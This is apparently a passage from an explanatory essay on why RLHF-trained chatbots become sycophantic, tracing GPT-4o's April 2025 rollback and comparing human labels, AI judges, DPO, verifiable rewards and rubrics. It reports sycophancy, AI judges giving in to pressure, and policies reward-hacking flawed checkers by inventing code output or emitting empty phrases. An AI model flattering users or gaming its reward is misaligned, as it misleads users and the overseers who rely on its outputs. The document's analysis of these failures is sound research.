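OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

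OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, says the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes, as an early assessment, that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably contributed to the shift.

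A shift like this can happen without any individual signal getting worse. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 1 point higher than agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 1.5 points higher than corrections. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, corrections lead by 0.75. If it makes up 50%, agreement leads by 0.25. With β = 0.25 and 20% agreement at the start, the trained policy agrees 1% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own.

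Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. A test that relies on users' approval is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model wins approval by agreeing with users.

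Outside commentators had less information than OpenAI. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the system prompt as a possible cause, whereas OpenAI's accounts attribute the sycophancy to training and mention the system prompt only as part of the repair. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first account as thin, welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. The second account still doesn't include the experiment that would identify the cause, which is to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

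OpenAI also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models without retraining them, adding a short profile of an invented user before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some sycophancy therefore depends on what developers include in the finished model's input.

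### Is comparison itself the problem?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that collecting more comparisons can't fix sycophancy. What makes an answer better depends on the user, the situation and many qualities at once, but a choice between two answers reduces all of this to a single bit. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, so the reward model can still learn it as a simple pattern. Cheng prefers asking people what is wrong with an answer, because errors such as false statements can be checked one by one, and each new prohibition rules out more bad answers. As support, Cheng cites methods that train only on bad answers and match ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics.

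The approach makes sense for claims that someone can verify. A rule against false statements about medicines would penalise the dangerous reassurance even if the user liked it. But the evidence does not show that comparisons inherently favour agreement. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons, preferred responses that agreed less with invalid moral claims. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models favoured corrections on most prompts.

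Other forms of feedback can favour agreement too. The signal OpenAI added was thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on single answers. A user who dislikes being corrected can press thumbs-down as easily as choose a more flattering alternative. People asked to look for errors also miss many, as the experiment with planted flaws in summaries showed.

Cheng's main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers by written principles. He credits it with making Claude less sycophantic, citing Sharma and colleagues. But they found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged. Claude 2's reward model used AI judgements only for harmlessness and relied on human comparisons for helpfulness, so Claude isn't a clean test of the theory. The Gemma result is further evidence that written principles don't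 guarantee a reward that discourages sycophancy.

Cheng presents no experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences. He predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers and agree less with false claims. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that comparisons cause sycophancy. In a better test, the same annotators would judge the same answers twice, once by choosing the better one and once by listing errors, and researchers would train a separate policy on each set of labels.

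### Which stage the evidence implicates

An ideal policy stage would also make whatever the reward model scores highly more frequent, so amplification is not a fault in the policy stage under the substitution test. Amplification can still give a small fault in the labels or the reward model a large effect. The policy stage is at fault when the policy starts out so sycophantic that it rarely corrects the user, which leaves few corrections to reward.

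| Evidence | Stage implicated | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annotators and Arena's voters favour agreement | Data | Users are often right, and the answers differ in other ways |
| Reward models favour flattery about as often as people | Data, if either | They disagree with people on individual pairs |
| A perfect judge selects far fewer sycophantic answers than Claude 2's reward model | Reward model or its labels | The researchers told the policy to be sycophantic |
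| AI judges' rubrics change how often a policy agrees | Reward | The effect is small, and the values were hand-picked |
| Models are sycophantic before preference training | Policy's starting point | Earlier training data may already reflect human preferences |
| OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO | Data, through the choice of models that wrote the answers | Another study found a much smaller increase |
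| OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update | Reward, through the mix of signals | OpenAI published no test of each change |

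## What changes when a stage is replaced

Developers can replace a faulty stage instead of repairing it. An AI system can label the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A program or a grader with a written rubric can score the answers. Each replacement removes some failures, keeps others and adds new ones.

### AI labels

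An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt, two answers and written criteria, then picks the answer that meets the criteria better. Developers can ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first or second. They store the verdicts in the same form as human labels, so the rest of the training can stay the same. If the judge gives a probability, such as 80% for answer A, the reward model can learn from that number as if 80 of 100 annotators had chosen A.

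An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it applies the same instructions to every pair. That should remove most careless labels and much of the variation in how annotators interpret "helpful". But the judge can't supply information missing from what it reads.

The main new problem is that a single AI judge repeats the same bias on every pair, whereas the quirks of many human annotators partly cancel out. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between any two judges.

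AI judges match human labels about as often as people match each other. Qwen3-14B agreed with 65% to 74% of the human labels in the test sets used by Lai and colleagues, which is close to the agreement between people in the early datasets, though the pairs were different. AI judges can still differ systematically from people when overall agreement is similar. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, chatbots preferred flattery much more strongly than people did.

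Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explained their choices. In one condition, the next message calmly referred to the rejected answer as the one the model had preferred. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. People missed 91% of similar swaps, but they had to rely on memory, while the models could still read their earlier choices.

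In another condition, the message described the choice correctly but claimed that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen models. This figure excludes two other models, for which a coding error had mixed the false account with the pressure.

Some models apparently relied on their own written reasons to spot the false account. When they had given only a choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also reports that models gave way more easily when their preference was weak, but he counted a preference as weak whenever it contradicted the human label, which is not the same as being weakly held.

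Nobody argues with the judge in an ordinary labelling run, so the 91.4% is not an error rate for AI labels. Changing a verdict can also be reasonable when two answers are nearly equal. The result is more worrying when the judge's input contains an opinion, for example when the user states a belief or an answer includes praise of itself. A policy could learn to exploit a judge that defers to such statements.

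### Direct preference optimisation

DPO keeps the comparisons but fits the policy to them directly. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x), the sum used for rescaling the probabilities, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

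loss = − average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The policy therefore contains an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Suppose the initial policy gives the correct, cautious answer about the two medicines 20% of the time and the confident wrong one 50%, and β is 0.25. If training changes these to 40% and 25%, the implicit rewards are 0.17 and −0.17. These rewards imply that 59% of annotators prefer the cautious answer. If 73% actually do, training continues until the odds of the cautious answer against the wrong one are about 55 times their starting value. The policy then gives the cautious answer in about 96% of the cases where it gives one of the two.

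DPO avoids several problems that come from having two models. In the Tulu experiments, a reward model built on a different base spoiled the training, which can't happen with DPO. DPO also doesn't sample answers during training, so it can't be slowed down by scores that barely differ among the policy's answers.

Label errors have the same effect as before. If confident tone leads 73% of annotators to choose the wrong answer, the same calculation puts the cautious answer's share of the two below 1%. Random errors do less damage. If they flip 20% of the labels, the cautious answer's share rises to roughly 80% instead of 96%. Wu notes that noise-corrected versions of DPO assume developers can identify the pattern of the errors.

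Poor generalisation also remains, because the policy has to extend its implicit reward to answers that nobody labelled. In the worked example with answers A, B, C and D, no annotator had seen D. The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of labelled answers, so if A, B and C keep their proportions, the loss is the same whether the policy never gives D or gives it 90% of the time. How often the trained policy gives D therefore depends on how the network generalises. The loss also stays the same if the chosen and rejected answers both become half as likely, in which case some other answer must become more likely.

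With a separate reward model, D would at least appear in the policy's samples, and an accurate score would suppress it. Basic DPO doesn't score the policy's samples during training, so the choice of answer pairs matters more, as it did for OLMo 3's sycophancy.

### Checking answers automatically

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage:

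A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Replacing human preferences and the reward model with a program that checks outputs against answer keys or tests removes the influence of tone and flattery, since a wrong answer fails however confidently it is stated. This works only where a program can recognise success, and it can reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. The answer keys or tests take the place of the preference data, and the checker takes the place of the reward model. Either can be wrong, so the substitution test still applies.

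Simple checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten but equivalent answers. Language models used as checkers more often accept wrong answers. The usefulness of a checker with random errors depends on

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

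On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero and make the policy worse when J is negative. In experiments, wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same J.

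### Do wrong answer keys matter?

Two studies from 2026 report seemingly conflicting results on how much noise this kind of training can tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports no safe threshold for wrong answer keys. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

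| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Source of wrong keys | The model's own wrong answers | The model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts |
| Check that the keys are wrong | Program, GPT-5 models and people | Program |
| Main accuracy measure | One answer per question, without random sampling | Average over 16 sampled answers |
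| Standard for success | Matching training on clean keys | Staying close to clean training or keeping the gains |

Gupta and Joshi attribute most such conflicts to the type of noise, because random flips do less harm than wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes. Noise type doesn't explain this conflict, since both studies used the model's own mistakes. But the studies may have differed in how many of the keys they counted as wrong really were. When Zhu and Kang rechecked an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong keys, they removed 16.4%, mostly because the keys were correct but written differently or the problem had several valid answers. If the same share of Rahman and colleagues' wrong keys were correct, about 59% of their keys would be wrong, not 70%.

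The choice of model explains part of the difference. Qwen's mathematical models had earlier been trained on much more mathematics than Llama. Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then learn even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Tolerance of errors in the data therefore depends partly on the policy's starting point. But Zhu and Kang's model also came from the Qwen mathematics family, so this can't be the whole explanation.

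The standard for success probably matters most. Suppose a model scores 40% before training, 70% after training on clean keys and 64% after training on noisy ones. The noisy keys led to a score 6 points lower but preserved 80% of the gain from clean keys, so one could reasonably call the result either a serious loss or robust learning. Keeping a gain is also easy for these models. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on a mathematics test, MATH-500, from only eight training problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Part of this may come from learning the expected answer format. The model may also have seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60%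 of each.

Zhu and Kang found that training on only wrong answer keys did no better than rewarding format alone. Their strongest evidence comes from a different task, turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 human-written examples and corrected 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original. Only the answer keys changed, so this is close to an ideal substitution test. The small loss at 10% noise in mathematics could be due to chance, but developers who can afford to correct their keys clearly should.

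### Errors that the policy can exploit

Noise that changes each time a question comes up does less damage than an answer key that is always wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Each time the policy returned to a problem, they decided at random whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of answers. At 20% reversals, the average score was within 1 point of clean training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. With so few runs, the 20% result is also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points.

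Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, so with a reversal rate p the average advantage shrinks to 1 − 2p times its clean value but keeps the correct sign as long as p is below 1/2. Flipping the results of individual answers appeared to do more harm. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was about 86%, compared with 90% for clean training.

Errors that follow a feature of the answer can be much worse, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it but mostly still calculated properly. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because once nearly every answer passed, the policy had little left to learn from. When the word was "python",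 the policy began writing code and inventing the code's output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since a word that the policy rarely used at first could still ruin training. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, it only delayed learning, because the policy could switch to another format. The task was artificial and the words were planted, but similar failures occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that accepted empty phrases. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

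### Rubrics

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers can write a rubric that lists criteria and assigns points to each, then have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for the medicines question might give 5 points for warning about the interaction, 2 for explaining the danger and 1 for recommending a pharmacist, and subtract 5 for calling the combination safe. The confident wrong answer would then score −5, however fluent it was.

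Unlike a comparison, a rubric records why one answer is better, so developers can inspect and correct the reasons. It also removes some of the ambiguity about which feature the label rewarded. But a rubric can leave out something important. If it didn't penalise false alarms, for example, a policy could collect most of the points by warning about every combination of medicines, including safe ones.

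The grader can also be wrong, usually by giving credit too easily. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet scientific ones, judged against a panel of stronger models. During training with the weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were actually unmet rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, that share did not rise, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong grader applied the criteria well, but meeting them did not make the answers better overall, so by the substitution test the fault lies in the rubric, the counterpart of the preference data.

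A better rubric can help even with the same kind of grader. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on a health benchmark when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't. Grading separate criteria may also make scores more useful for training. In another study they cite, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

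### Where human comparisons are still used

Developers often combine these methods. In 2025, NVIDIA was still collecting human comparisons for HelpSteer3-Preference and training policies with learned reward models in *Nemotron-Cascade*. DeepSeek, by contrast, used rule-based rewards for its reasoning model R1, partly because they are harder to exploit than learned ones.

Less is known about commercial chatbots. The clicks OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update are human feedback but not comparisons. ChatGPT's side-by-side answers show that OpenAI also collects comparisons, but they don't show how much of its training depends on them. Google DeepMind's proposal to combine human and AI labels does not describe how Google trains its models.

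Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with one stage replaced unless they have the company's labels, its reward models and the weight it gives each signal.
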